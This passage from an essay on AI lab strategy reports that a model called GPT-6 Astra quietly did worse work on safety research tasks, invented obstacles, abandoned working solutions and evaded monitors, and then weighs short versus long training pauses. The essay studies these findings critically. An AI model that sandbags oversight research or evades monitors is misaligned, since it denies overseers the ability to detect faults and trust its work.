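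The LessWrong critic suspects that OpenAI is fixing one symptom at a time. In tests that resembled ordinary office work, Astra still caused unintended harm in 3% of cases under the default settings, compared with 8% for Sol. That drop is useful, but it is smaller than the improvement on the planted target, which suggests that the perfect score there overstates how much had changed.

Astra also had a fault that Sol hadn't shown. Mowshowitz reported in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra quietly doing worse work on safety research, inventing obstacles and abandoning solutions that worked. In a test with matched tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when researchers described the work as safety research and about 16% when they described it as improving capabilities. OpenAI's monitors didn't flag most of the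 sessions.

One of the researchers thought Astra might find such tasks suspicious and avoid refusing openly, so the result doesn't prove a plot against safety work. Nate Soares of MIRI still took it as a sign that "it's time to back off". His conclusion goes further than one test can support, but the finding is bad for any plan that relies on AI to speed up alignment research, because the help may be worse where the lab needs it most.

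The tools for finding such faults seem to be getting weaker as well. OpenAI warned in Astra's system card that if models kept becoming harder to monitor, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect misbehavior. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors. On 3 December OpenAI wrote that it wants to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test", according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026). Encouragingly, the company also reported that models that think more about how they will be graded heeded warnings more often in real work than in similar tests.

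This record fits Lifland's estimate somewhat better than Amodei's, because quick repairs help only if the lab can still find the faults. But it covers half a year at a company that was also rushing to release products. Nobody has yet spent a year mainly on alignment with models this capable, so Amodei's estimate hasn't had a fair test.

### What each belief implies for a lab

If Amodei is right, a lab like OpenAI can use every extra month it gets, so it should support a law that slows it and its American rivals equally, and spend the time on alignment and monitoring. It can sell models with limits in the meantime and resume training once outsiders have verified its fixes. Giving up training permanently would be a poor choice if the lab is more careful than its rivals.

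If Lifland is right, no series of short pauses will give OpenAI enough time, however well it uses them. It would help most by making a long collective stop more likely. In August it could have asked the US government to extend its pause to every American lab and begin talks with China, and offered to stay paused while the government decided. Stopping sales of existing models would matter much less than stopping the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August.

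Lifland's plan allows American labs to resume if talks fail, and OpenAI's monitoring, security and alignment research would then matter a great deal. So on his view good practices are still useful, but a lab shouldn't treat them as enough to justify building superintelligence in the next few years.
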